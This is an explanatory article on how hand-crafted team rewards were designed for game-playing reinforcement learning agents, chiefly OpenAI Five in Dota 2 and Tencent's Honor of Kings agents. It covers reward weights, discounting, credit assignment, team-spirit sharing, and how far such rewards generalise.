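# Hand-crafted team rewards in multi-agent games such as Dota 2, and how far they generalise

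## Background: the game, the learning agents and the problem of rewarding a team

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. A hand-crafted team reward is a set of rules, written by people, for rewarding several such programs that play a game as a team. Their designers choose which game events earn reward, how much each event earns, and how much of one player's reward goes to its teammates.

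The best documented case is OpenAI Five, a team of five artificial players that OpenAI built for the video game Dota 2. In April 2019 it beat OG, becoming the first AI system to defeat the reigning world champions in an esport. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and lists its rewards event by event. Such a reward may generalise in two senses. The trained players may cope with opponents and teammates they have never met, or the same reward rules may produce good players in other settings.

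### The game

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game for two teams of five. Each player chooses one character, called a hero, from more than a hundred with different abilities, and controls it for the whole game. The teams have their bases in opposite corners of a square map, and each base contains a large structure called the ancient. A team wins only by destroying the other side's ancient.

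Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers along the lanes shoot at enemies who come close. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

Players spend much of a game getting stronger. Kills earn a hero gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which raises its level and unlocks abilities. Only the hero that strikes the final blow on a creep (the "last hit") gets its gold, and players cannot give gold to one another. A hero that dies comes back after a delay. Some heroes start weak but become powerful once they are rich, while others are most useful for healing and protecting them, so players on a good team often leave gold for a teammate. A hero's wealth and its team's chance of winning therefore usually, but not always,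 rise together, which makes gold an imperfect basis for rewarding agents.

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five played a slightly reduced version, with 17 heroes and without the few items that let one player control several units at once.

### How the agents learn

A learning player is an agent, and its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. More exactly, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

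r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1, so a reward counts for less the further off it is. In the post that introduced OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) translated γ into a half-life: at 0.998 a reward loses half its weight for every 46 seconds of game time that it lies in the future, and at 0.9997 for every five minutes. Berner and colleagues use a closely related measure, the horizon H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. A half-life is about 0.7 of a horizon.

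OpenAI Five's policy is a neural network that also learns to predict how much reward is still to come. Training makes the actions in a stretch of play more probable if the stretch brings more reward than the network predicted, and less probable if it brings less. The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, makes these changes in small steps. Its only measure of a good move in Dota is the reward that follows.

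OpenAI Five trained through self-play, in which agents play against copies of themselves. It played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%, because an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can forget how to play against other opponents. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the training data in self-play improve as the agent does, whereas a system that learns from a fixed dataset can only be as good as the dataset. Self-play also requires a lot of practice, and by April 2019 OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

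### OpenAI Five

Five identical copies of a network with about 159 million parameters control one hero each. Every copy has its own memory and an extra input that identifies its hero. Otherwise the copies receive nearly the same information, because a Dota team shares its vision, and they have no separate channel for sending each other messages. Each copy acts on every fourth frame, which is 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a game. Berner and colleagues give figures of around 80 moves for a game of chess and 150 for Go. At each decision the network receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Hand-written scripts handle a few decisions, such as which items to buy and how to steer the courier that delivers them.

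The network started from random parameters and was not trained to imitate human games, although in 2017 OpenAI had collected 5.8 million expert games and called imitation a well-established place to start for the five-player version. Human games had one small influence on the training. When the team randomised the heroes' equipment for variety, it drew the substitutes from the items people usually buy. Human knowledge of how to play Dota well therefore reached the agents mainly through the scripts and the reward.

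The project's public life ran for less than two years:

- 11 August 2017: a bot for the one-against-one version of the game beats the professional player Dendi on stage at The International, the annual world championship, as OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced the same day.
- 25 June 2018: OpenAI presents OpenAI Five, which has begun to beat amateur teams.
- August 2018: the system wins a public match against five strong players, four of them with professional experience, according to OpenAI (2018), but loses both its games at The International, as OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported.
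- 13 April 2019: it beats OG by two games to none.
- 15 April 2019: OpenAI (2019) retires it as a competitor, with a four-day trial open to the public still to come.

### Why a reward for winning alone is slow to learn from

The simplest reward for a Dota agent would be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Researchers call this a sparse reward because it comes only with the final outcome. It measures exactly what the designer wants, but it doesn't show which decisions led to the result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), an overview of multi-agent reinforcement learning, gives the example of chess, where the winner is rewarded after the last move even though earlier moves contributed to the win. In Dota, the five heroes together make about 100,000 decisions in a game, and a sparse reward gives them only one result to learn from.

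Discounting makes the problem worse. OpenAI's usual setting for early training was a γ of 0.9993, which gives a horizon of about 180 seconds. At that setting, a win 20,000 decisions away has less than a millionth of its full weight, so an agent in the opening minutes would have practically no reason to prefer winning to losing. The designer can lengthen the horizon to an hour, so that the win keeps a little under half its weight. But the training algorithm then also credits or blames each decision for everything that happens over the following hour, most of which the decision didn't cause. The learning signal is still present on average, but it is so noisy that the agent needs many more games to learn from it.

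OpenAI tried this twice, measuring skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results. Berner and colleagues set random play at 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of the time. A hand-coded bot that could defeat beginners but not amateurs was rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254.

In a small-scale ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution, the researchers trained a five-hero team on wins and losses only. To their surprise, the team reached a skill rating of 155, far above the hand-coded bot, though it needed much more play to get there than a team trained with the full reward. It played the beginnings of games less well but learned to coordinate fights towards the end, as one would expect if credit first reaches the decisions closest to the final result. The comparison is imperfect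 because the win-only run used a one-hour horizon and the baseline used 180 seconds, but a win-only run with the shorter horizon would hardly have been worth starting.

The earlier experiment used the one-against-one bot. OpenAI reported that, when trained on wins and losses alone, the bot learned about ten times more slowly, stalled for a while partway through, and reached 70 points, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best bot. (The one-against-one game has its own scale, so these figures are not comparable with the 155.) Both experiments suggest that agents can learn from a reward for winning alone but need much more computation to do so, which was a serious objection in a project that already needed thousands of processors running for months.

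### Which moment, and which teammate

This difficulty is generally called credit assignment, which means working out which past action, and which agent's action, led to a reward. Training a team involves both parts of this problem, whereas training the one-against-one bot involved only the first.

Suppose four heroes destroy an enemy tower half an hour into a game while the fifth wanders off alone and dies, and the team wins fifteen minutes later. Temporal credit assignment is working out that the attack on the tower mattered, among everything else in those 45 minutes. Credit assignment between agents is working out that four heroes contributed to the attack and the fifth did not. If all five receive the same reward for the win, training makes the fifth hero's wandering more probable along with the attack. Since all five copies of OpenAI Five share their parameters, this mistaken update would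 change the network that controls every hero. The error averages out only over many games, in which wandering off coincides with losing slightly more often than with winning.

Du and colleagues describe two problems that can arise when agents share a team reward. Some agents become complacent because they keep receiving the reward whatever they do, which is known as the lazy agent problem. Agents also struggle to distinguish the effects of a teammate trying something new from chance events in the game.

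Assigning credit to the right steps does not ensure that it goes to the right agents. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an earlier method, AREL, spreads a late reward back over the steps that led to it but does not fully capture which agent contributed what. Both problems also arise in teams of language models that work through a task together. *COSAC* (2026) notes that a single team reward can be divided among the agents in many ways that fit it equally well, so it does not determine what each one contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives an extreme example of the timing problem, in which one critical message can turn a run of 1,500 steps from failure into success, but a single final reward gives the agents only a faint signal about any one decision.

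Reward shaping is the hand-crafted answer to the timing problem. It adds rewards for intermediate events to the reward for the final goal, so that the agent learns faster. The one-against-one bot, for instance, received rewards for its health and its last hits as well as for winning. Rewarding a last hit gives the agent positive feedback within a second or so, rather than at the end of the game.

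To make clear which teammate earned a reward, the designer can choose who receives it. A solo reward goes only to the agent that acted, and a team reward goes to every member of the team. In OpenAI Five, a hero that picks up gold earns a solo reward, while all five heroes receive a team reward when an enemy tower falls. Solo rewards make credit clear, but they also change the agents' goals. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players all want to win until somebody offers each of them money for every goal he scores. A player who used to pass when that was the better choice may now prefer to shoot. OpenAI's designers wanted clear credit early in training and teamwork later, so they shifted from one towards the other by adjusting a number they called team spirit.

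### Two kinds of transfer

What an agent learns depends on its reward and on the other players it trains with. An agent's population is the set of teammates and opponents it plays with in training or testing. OpenAI Five's training population consisted only of its current and past versions, and its test population included OG.

Policy transfer means using trained agents in a new setting. In April 2019, for example, OpenAI let people play some of the heroes on OpenAI Five's team. The network had previously had only copies of itself as teammates and received no extra training to play with people, but it could do so in what OpenAI called a rudimentary way.

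Reward transfer means using the same reward function to train new agents in a new setting. The closest example in the Dota project is Rerun, a second agent that Berner and colleagues trained from scratch after the match against OG, using the project's final code and shaped reward. After two months, with about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. This is a mild case of transfer, since the game was the same and Rerun also reused the network design and training settings. Still, Rerun used the reward without the previously trained network. In the main training run, OpenAI carried both through ten months of game updates, with minor tweaks to the reward, so that run's success could be due to either.

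Success at one kind of transfer is weak evidence about the other. An agent might cope with any human opponent even though its reward would make no sense outside Dota. For example, OpenAI Five's reward includes a penalty for losing the courier, which most games don't have. A reward that would work well in many games could still produce agents that play badly with an unfamiliar teammate if they trained only with copies of themselves.

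## Choosing which events to reward and how much

Irpan wrote *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* in August 2017, before OpenAI had published any details of its one-against-one bot. He guessed that the bot's reward gave partial credit for things like experience, gold or health. He described reward shaping as one of the main ways to build knowledge of a specific problem into a learning system, and warned that tuning such a reward "can be a huge pain".

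According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI team members who knew Dota well wrote OpenAI Five's reward function once, at the start of the project, and made only minor tweaks when the game changed. The reward consisted mostly of statistics that human players use to judge how they are doing, which OpenAI listed in 2018 as including net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. Berner and colleagues report no experiments with other weights, apart from runs without any shaping and a run without one particular penalty, so although the reward worked, nobody knows how close it was to the best one.

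### The reward table

Each event has a weight, and the agent earns that weight multiplied by the amount of whatever happened. A hero that picks up 100 gold at 0.006 per unit earns 0.6. The training code rescales all rewards by their typical spread, so only the ratios between the weights matter. The weights were as follows, with a dash where the 2018 version had no such reward:

| Purpose | Event | 2018 | Final | Solo or team |
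|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting stronger | Experience, per unit | 0.002 | 0.002 | Solo |
| | Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.006 | Solo |
| | Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | – | 0.0006 | Solo |
| | Last hit on an enemy creep | +0.16 | −0.16 | Solo |
| | Last hit on an allied creep (a "deny") | 0.2 | 0.15 | Solo |
| Fighting and surviving | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 | Solo |
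| | Dying | −1 | −1 | Solo |
| | Health, from empty to full | 2 | 2 | Solo |
| | Mana, from empty to full | 0.75 | 0.75 | Solo |
| | Death of the courier | – | −2 | Team |
| Taking the map | First-tier tower | 2.25 | 2.25 | Team |
| | Second-tier tower | 3 | 3 | Team |
| | Third-tier tower | 4.5 | 4.5 | Team |
| | Fourth-tier tower | 2.25 | 2.25 | Team |
| | Shrine | 2.25 | 2.25 | Team |
| | Barracks | 6 | 6 | Team |
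| | Destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | 4 | Team |
| | Gaining the Aegis | – | 5 | Team |
| Winning | Enemy ancient's health, from full to empty | 5 | 5 | Team |
| | Winning the game | 5 | 5 | Team |
| Exploring | Being outside an assigned lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second | Solo |

Most of the solo rewards concern a hero's own strength. The agent earns a reward for gaining gold and keeps it when the gold is spent. Otherwise every purchase would count as a loss, and the agent would have a reason to hoard. Killing a friendly creep, called a deny, earns a small reward because it keeps the enemy from getting the creep's gold.

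The agent loses reward when a hero's health or mana (the energy used for abilities) falls, and earns it back when they recover. Casting a spell that uses a fifth of a hero's mana loses the agent 0.15 in reward, so it should cast the spell only if it expects something in return. Even so, Berner and colleagues found that the final version of OpenAI Five used abilities with long recharge times more readily than people do, who tend to save them for a better moment.

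The team rewards are mainly for events that bring the enemy's ancient within reach. Each of the five heroes receives the full amount, so destroying a first-tier tower earns the team 11.25 in total. Barracks earn more than any other building except the ancient, because destroying them strengthens the attackers' creeps. The last one earns an extra 4, when those creeps become stronger still on all three lanes. A team gets the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once, by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral creature.

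At the start of a game, a first-tier tower is worth as much reward to each hero as 375 gold, and dying cancels the reward from 167 gold. In setting the rewards, the designers were choosing these exchange rates. An agent's only measure of a tower's importance is how much more reward it gets from damaging one than from whatever else it could do in the same half-minute.

### The game knowledge inside the numbers

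The strangest entry in OpenAI's list is the 0.6 penalty for killing an enemy hero, which every Dota player tries to do. The penalty offsets part of the reward the agent has already received for the kill through gold and experience. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, the hero receives 1.8 for the gold and 0.4 for the experience, a total of 2.2. Without the penalty, the kill would be worth about as much as a first-tier tower. The penalty reduces the total to 1.6, so the agent still gains from the kill, but less.

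The designers give the team two-thirds of a building's reward gradually, as the building loses health, and the remaining third when it falls. For a first-tier tower, each hero earns 0.15 for every tenth of the tower's health lost and another 0.75 when it falls. The gradual part gives agents feedback from the first few hits, long before they can destroy a tower. The lump sum gives them a reason to finish destroying it, since a tower with almost no health left still shoots as hard as one at full health.

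Health follows a curve. If x is the fraction of its maximum health that a hero has left, its health score is

2 × (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

The part after the multiplication sign is the average of a straight line, x, and a curve, 1 − (1 − x)⁴, that rises steeply from zero and then flattens out. Both run from 0 for a dead hero to 1 for a healthy one. Losing the first quarter of the hero's health lowers the agent's reward by about 0.25, the second by 0.31, the third by 0.50 and the last by 0.93. Dying subtracts another 1. A unit of health counts five times as much as health reaches zero as it does at full health. This matches how people think about the game, because damage that hardly matters to a healthy hero can kill a wounded one.

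Berner and colleagues never tuned the health reward curve after setting it. They report that people are often cautious when their hero is low on health, while OpenAI Five seemed to judge very finely when an attack by a badly wounded hero was worth the risk. The agents probably avoided becoming timid because the curve only sets how much reward they lose when they lose health, and they learned when that loss was worth accepting.

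The designers also had to correct for time. A hero that struggles to kill one weak creep in the opening minutes can kill several with a single stroke by the end, so the late game produces far more reward of every kind. Training would then concentrate on the late game and neglect the opening, although a team that plays its opening badly may never recover. OpenAI therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

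0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20, 0.22 after 30 and 0.10 after 45. A first-tier tower, worth 2.25 at the start, is worth 1.35 at 10 minutes and 0.49 at 30.

The 5 points for winning do not shrink, so the factor makes a win worth more relative to the other rewards as the game goes on. At the start, a win is worth a little more than two first-tier towers, or 833 gold. Half an hour later, it is worth ten towers, or about 3,900 gold. The shaped rewards therefore dominate early, when the win is too distant to guide the agents, and fade as it comes closer. The direct penalty for dying also falls, to about 0.2 at 30 minutes, although a late death keeps a hero out of play for longer and can lose the game. Agents have to learn the danger of late deaths from the rewards tied to towers, the ancient and the result.

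### What changed after 2018

The 2018 version stated its building rewards differently. A standing tower gave its team a score of its weight × (1 + 2 × the fraction of health left), and the agents' reward was the change in that score. A first-tier tower, with a weight of 0.75, scored 2.25 when intact, 0.75 just before it fell and 0 afterwards, which matches the later rule exactly. The total reward for the ancient also stayed the same, because the final version combined the 2018 rewards of 2.5 for its fall and 2.5 for the victory into a single 5.

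Even the lane penalty may not have changed. If OpenAI applied the 2018 penalty of 0.02 at each decision, 7.5 times a second, the total was 0.15 per second.

Most of the real differences are additions, and at least two of them reflect how OpenAI expanded the game its agents played. In June 2018, OpenAI was still working on adding Roshan, so the agents could not yet have earned the Aegis. The penalty for losing the courier was probably added for a similar reason. Early matches allowed several couriers, but on 18 August 2018 OpenAI switched to the normal rule of one, which made each loss more serious.

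The time factor also changed. In 2018 it applied to all rewards, apparently including the win. If so, destroying the ancient and winning at 30 minutes earned each hero about 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 under the final rule. The final rule therefore gave agents a much stronger incentive to win long games.

The change of sign on last hits is harder to explain. In 2018 the agent received 0.16 for each last hit, on top of the reward for the creep's gold and experience, while in the final version it lost 0.16. Berner and colleagues say the deduction lowers the total for a last hit to about 0.4, which puts the gold and experience at about 0.56. With the earlier sign, the total would have been about 0.72, nearly twice as much. A misprint is possible but unlikely, because the notes accompanying each version fit its sign. It is unclear when or why the change was made, since the project's log of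 major changes leaves out tweaks to reward weights. Even with the higher reward, the agents were only about as good at last-hitting as the median Dota player, according to Blitz, a professional commentator who watched test matches in the first half of 2018.

### How weights go wrong

At one stage of the project, all five heroes walked down a single lane together and fought whoever they met. Under this reward, that was sensible in the short run, because five heroes win most fights against one or two and gain gold and experience immediately. But nobody collects the gold on the other two lanes, so the heroes later end up poorer than they should be. Berner and colleagues call this a large local minimum, meaning a habit that training struggles to leave because small departures from it make things worse. For example, a hero that goes alone to an empty lane is more likely to die there than to discover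 a better strategy.

OpenAI responded by assigning each hero a random subset of the lanes at the start of each training game. The system told the network which lanes these were and, until a randomly chosen time, penalised the hero for leaving them. At the final rate, ten seconds in the wrong lane early in the game reduced the reward by 1.5, more than dying did. OpenAI wanted the agents to experience many arrangements of heroes rather than learn a correct one, and in real matches they were free to go anywhere.

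The researchers later ran an ablation without the assignments and found that the assignments had provided little benefit. They concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary in the end. It may still have been needed earlier, because the rest of the system had changed since the crowding appeared. Such rules accumulate because designers see bad behaviour go away after they add a penalty and, without an ablation, assume that the penalty was responsible.

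Earlier versions of OpenAI Five tended to fight group battles rather than build up resources. As a result, they won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes, if they didn't. Berner and colleagues suspect that the shaped reward influenced this style of play. With more training, the agents learned to avoid fights and gather resources when they were behind.

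An event may not need a reward. Good players sometimes walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the two sides' creeps meet closer to the player's own tower. OpenAI gave the one-against-one bot a specific reward for this "creep blocking". Then a team member left a two-against-two version training while he went on holiday, and it learned to block creeps without that reward.

Because of a bug, the version of OpenAI Five that beat amateur teams in 2018 received a large penalty whenever a hero reached level 25, which is a mark of success in the game. The forum post *jsevillamol's shortform* presents this as a counterexample to the common view that small errors in a goal grow into large failures under optimisation, but calls it hardly conclusive. It suggests distorting a reward on purpose to see how much distortion it takes before behaviour breaks down.

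His caution seems right, because the bug affected very little of the game. Heroes reach level 25 late, if at all, and OpenAI Five's four recorded games in June 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. Few of its decisions could have brought the penalty closer. The agents also trained against copies of themselves with the same bug, so avoiding level 25 put neither side at a disadvantage. OpenAI compared the buggy code with a version that fixed several bugs at once, including crashes, so the effect of this bug alone is unknown.

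A wrong weight on a common event can do much more damage. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a team of five heroes for a smaller game of the same kind. The agents practised only in a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what the game will do next, and were then tested in the real game. In two runs they rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. Kills and deaths in the real games also fell, and games ran to the time limit, because the agents were learning not to fight. The reward included a penalty for dying, and the simulator gave too much experience to heroes that stayed safe, so avoiding the enemy scored well in training.

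Kieto's final reward halves the reward for experience and drops the death penalty. Dropping the penalty alone only delayed the collapse by about ten updates. A term in the training objective prevented it by keeping the policy close to an earlier one that had done well in real games. So the penalty's weight was one of several causes, and the simulator was another. OpenAI Five also had a death penalty but did not stop fighting. Whether a penalty of 1 is harmless depends on what other rewards the agent can earn and how accurately its training environment assigns them.

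### Decisions left to scripts

Designers can also take a decision away from the agents, in which case it needs no reward. OpenAI Five inherited parts of the hand-coded bot, and at the time of the match against OG, scripts still made four kinds of decision:

- Abilities: each hero has four, and a fixed schedule determined which one to improve at each level.
- Items: the script kept up a stock of consumables, such as healing items, until a certain time in the game and bought everything else in a fixed order for each hero.
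- Inventory: a hero can use only six of its items at a time, and a simple rule kept roughly the most valuable ones in those slots.
- The courier: a small set of rules controlled its deliveries.

The item and ability schedules varied between training games to prepare the agents for opponents who made different choices. A team's poorest players traditionally buy the items that serve everyone, such as the wards that let the team see more of the map. The network therefore predicted how each hero's wealth would rank at the end of the game, and the script used the prediction to choose who should buy these items.

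A script controlled each team's courier, so the penalty of 2 for losing it could teach the agents little about protecting it. But OpenAI subtracted each team's average reward from the other team's, so a team was also rewarded for killing the enemy's courier. The penalty was probably most useful for encouraging those kills.

Berner and colleagues believe the agents would eventually have played better without the scripts, but saw no need to remove them once the system was superhuman. Moving a decision from a script to the network was also risky. Until December 2018, a script controlled buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When the team first gave this decision to the network all at once, the network used buyback less well than the script had, and the agents began adapting their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. The team then gave the network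 control in a gradually increasing share of training games, from none to all. In other cases, the agents quickly learned never to use a new action, so they never found the rare situations where it helped.

Roshan posed a similar problem that a large reward alone could not solve. Taking the Aegis from him earned the same reward as a win, but the agents were too weak to kill him early in training and learned to stay away. By the time they were strong enough, the habit was fixed. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random in training games, anywhere from zero to full, so that even weak teams sometimes killed him and collected the reward.

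### A second team of designers

Tencent's reward tables for *Honor of Kings* show how much the choice of rewards was a matter of taste. *Honor of Kings* is a mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2, the multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). Both have heroes, lanes, towers and gold, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes *Honor of Kings* as less complex, with a smaller map, fewer skills and active items, and usually shorter games.

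Tencent's researchers started with the one-against-one game. Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge OpenAI Five's reward as their inspiration. A year later, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented agents for the five-against-five game, with a longer and rather different list. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022) then introduced a version of the game for outside researchers, with a basic set of rewards that they can change. The main weights compare as follows:

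| Event | OpenAI Five, final | *Honor of Kings*, 1v1 (2019) | *Honor of Kings*, 5v5 (2020) | Arena's basic set (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, per unit | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Experience, per unit | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Health | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mana | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Killing a hero | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Towers | 2.25 to 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
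| Winning | 5 | none separately | 2.5 | none separately |

The 2019 list closely resembles OpenAI's, including the negative weight on kills, but is much shorter, as one would expect for a duel. It has no separate entry for winning because the weight of 10 applies to the health of the player's base as well as the towers. Last hits have a positive weight (+0.5), as in OpenAI's 2018 version but not its final one. Ye and colleagues (2019) used the same reward for every hero they trained, including a mage, a marksman and an assassin. The agents beat five leading professionals, each playing a hero he specialised in, and lost one game across the five matches.

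For the team game, the designers dropped the negative weight and gave a full point for a kill. They also rewarded assists, which OpenAI's 2018 post mentions but its table leaves out. In Dota, a hero that helps with a kill can still earn gold and experience for it. Other new entries cover attacking neutral monsters, damaging enemy heroes and revealing invisible ones. The designers also added a penalty of 0.00001 for doing nothing, which could hardly have mattered. If it applies at each decision, a hero would lose 0.1 points over 10,000 idle decisions.

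The 2020 list also applies a curve to health, described only as health "to the fourth power". Read literally, this would be the opposite of OpenAI's curve, because nearly all the loss in reward would come as a hero dropped from full health to half, and almost none just before death. The phrase may be loose wording for a curve more like OpenAI's.

With advice from game experts, the researchers also sorted their list of rewards into five groups: farming, kills and deaths, damage, attacking buildings, and winning. The network predicted the future reward from each group separately and then combined the predictions. In an ablation, this produced stronger agents than using a single prediction, as OpenAI Five did. The result supports the grouping, but it doesn't show that the weights were well chosen.

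These agents also beat professionals, winning 40 of 42 matches. One successful team reward therefore gives −0.6 for a kill and another gives +1. In both games a kill also brings gold and experience, and an agent responds to the total reward, so the two weights conflict less than their opposite signs suggest. The difference still suggests that designers can set any one weight within a wide range, but how wide is unknown because neither team trained the same agents with both lists of rewards.

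The Arena's basic set comes closest to reusing OpenAI's reward in another game. Its weights for gold, health, mana, dying and killing are identical to OpenAI Five's. The rewards still differ, because a weight of 0.006 per unit of gold has a different effect in a game where players earn gold at a different rate, and because towers and experience count for far more in the Arena than in OpenAI's table. The designers mainly carried over the list of things to reward and the idea of slightly reducing the reward for a kill.

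## Sharing the reward among teammates

The event weights gave every hero a raw reward. Before the agents trained on this reward, OpenAI's code subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one team could gain only at the other's expense. It also blended each hero's reward with its own team's average, in a proportion that OpenAI called team spirit and wrote as τ.

### Subtracting the enemy team's average

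If one hero earns 1 and the other nine earn nothing, the hero's team averages 0.2, so each of the five enemies loses 0.2. Those losses add up to 1 and cancel the hero's gain. More generally, if team A's raw rewards add up to A and team B's to B, each hero on team A loses B/5, which leaves the team with A − B in total. Team B ends up with B − A, so the ten rewards always sum to zero.

Winning is already zero-sum, but most of the shaped rewards are not. Two teams that avoided each other and killed creeps all game would both collect plenty of gold and experience. In self-play the same network controls both sides, so training could settle into such a truce because it raises everyone's reward. Subtracting the other team's reward leaves both teams with a net reward of zero if they earn the same amount during the truce.

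The subtraction also rewards defence, which has no entry of its own in the reward table. When a first-tier tower falls, each attacker gains 2.25 and each defender loses 2.25, so saving a tower matters as much as taking one. When a hero dies, it loses 1, its team's average falls by 0.2, and each of the five opponents gains 0.2. The drawback is that even opponents who had nothing to do with the kill gain, so every hero's reward now changes with events far away on the map.

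### The team spirit formula

If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average of the five rewards on its team, the hero finally receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team's average. Applying this formula before or after subtracting the enemy team's average gives the same result, because the subtraction takes the same amount from every hero on a team.

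Leaving the enemy team aside, if one hero again earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The total is 1 in both cases because the formula only moves reward between teammates. In general, a hero keeps 1 − 0.8τ of any reward it earns, and each teammate gets τ/5 of it.

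Now suppose that a hero can give up 1 so that a teammate gains 2. Early in the game this could mean dying so that a teammate can collect 333 gold. The team as a whole gains 1, so the average is again 0.2, and the hero that made the sacrifice receives

−(1 − τ) + 0.2τ = −1 + 1.2τ

This is positive only if τ is above 0.83. At τ = 0.3 the hero loses 0.64 by helping, so training will teach it not to help. More generally, a sacrifice increases the hero's reward only if the teammate gains more than 5/τ − 4 times what the hero gives up. The table gives this threshold for several values of τ, along with the amount of gold a hero would have to collect at the start of a game to match its reward for a first-tier tower.

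| τ | Share the hero keeps | Share each teammate gets | Gain needed to repay a sacrifice of 1 | Gold equal to a first-tier tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no gain is enough | 375 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 21 | 446 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 493 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 1,042 |
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1.15 | 1,674 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1,875 |

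The last column changes because team spirit dilutes solo rewards but not team rewards. When a tower falls, all five heroes earn 2.25, so the average is also 2.25 and each hero receives 2.25 whatever τ is. When only one hero earns 2.25 in gold, the average is 0.45, which is all that hero receives at τ = 1. As Berner and colleagues point out, a team reward then weighs five times as much as a solo reward with the same number in the table.

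Raising τ therefore makes heroes take account of each other and also gives buildings and winning more weight relative to gold, health and staying alive. If agents play better after τ goes up, either change could be the reason. To separate the two, one would have to shrink the team rewards as τ rises, and Berner and colleagues report no such run.

At τ = 1, each hero's immediate reward is the same whichever hero picks up the gold. The agents can then learn from later rewards, for destroying towers and for winning, which hero should get the most gold. During training, OpenAI Five began to concentrate its resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. A high τ should encourage this, because at a low τ a hero that leaves a creep to a teammate gives up most of the reward for it. However, no experiment links the behaviour to τ.

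### Clear credit against teamwork

Full sharing makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions do. A simple model gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose that the five heroes' raw rewards vary independently and by the same amount, and that a hero's action affects only its own raw reward. At τ = 1, a fifth of that effect reaches the hero, mixed with equally large contributions from four teammates who were doing something else. Training then needs five times as much experience to detect the effect as reliably as at τ = 0. For other values the multiplier is

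1 + 4(τ/5)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

which comes to 1.02 at τ = 0.3, 1.11 at 0.5 and 1.79 at 0.8. On these assumptions a moderate amount of sharing costs almost nothing, and most of the cost comes close to τ = 1. Real heroes fight side by side and affect each other's rewards, so the figures are only a guide. But they agree with Berner and colleagues' observation that a lower team spirit made the updates to the network less erratic early in training, when the agents still had to learn how to hit, dodge and cast spells.

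Sharing a reward can keep an inexperienced agent from learning useful play. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) describes an experiment in a simpler team game, where one learning agent played two against two with scripted players in the other three positions. The agent earned 1 for a goal and 0.8 whenever anyone on its team won possession, with matching penalties for conceding and for losing possession. It learned neither to attack nor to defend. This shared reward credited the agent for its teammate's tackles, which it had no part in. When the 0.8 depended only on the agent's own wins and losses of possession, it became a useful attacker. When it was also penalised for possession lost by its teammate, it became a defender.

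Du and colleagues note that individual rewards, the opposite extreme, can create social dilemmas, in which each agent does what is best for itself and the group ends up worse off. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe such a case among robots crossing a crowded grid in *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. Robots that each maximise their own reward often block one another's path or collide.

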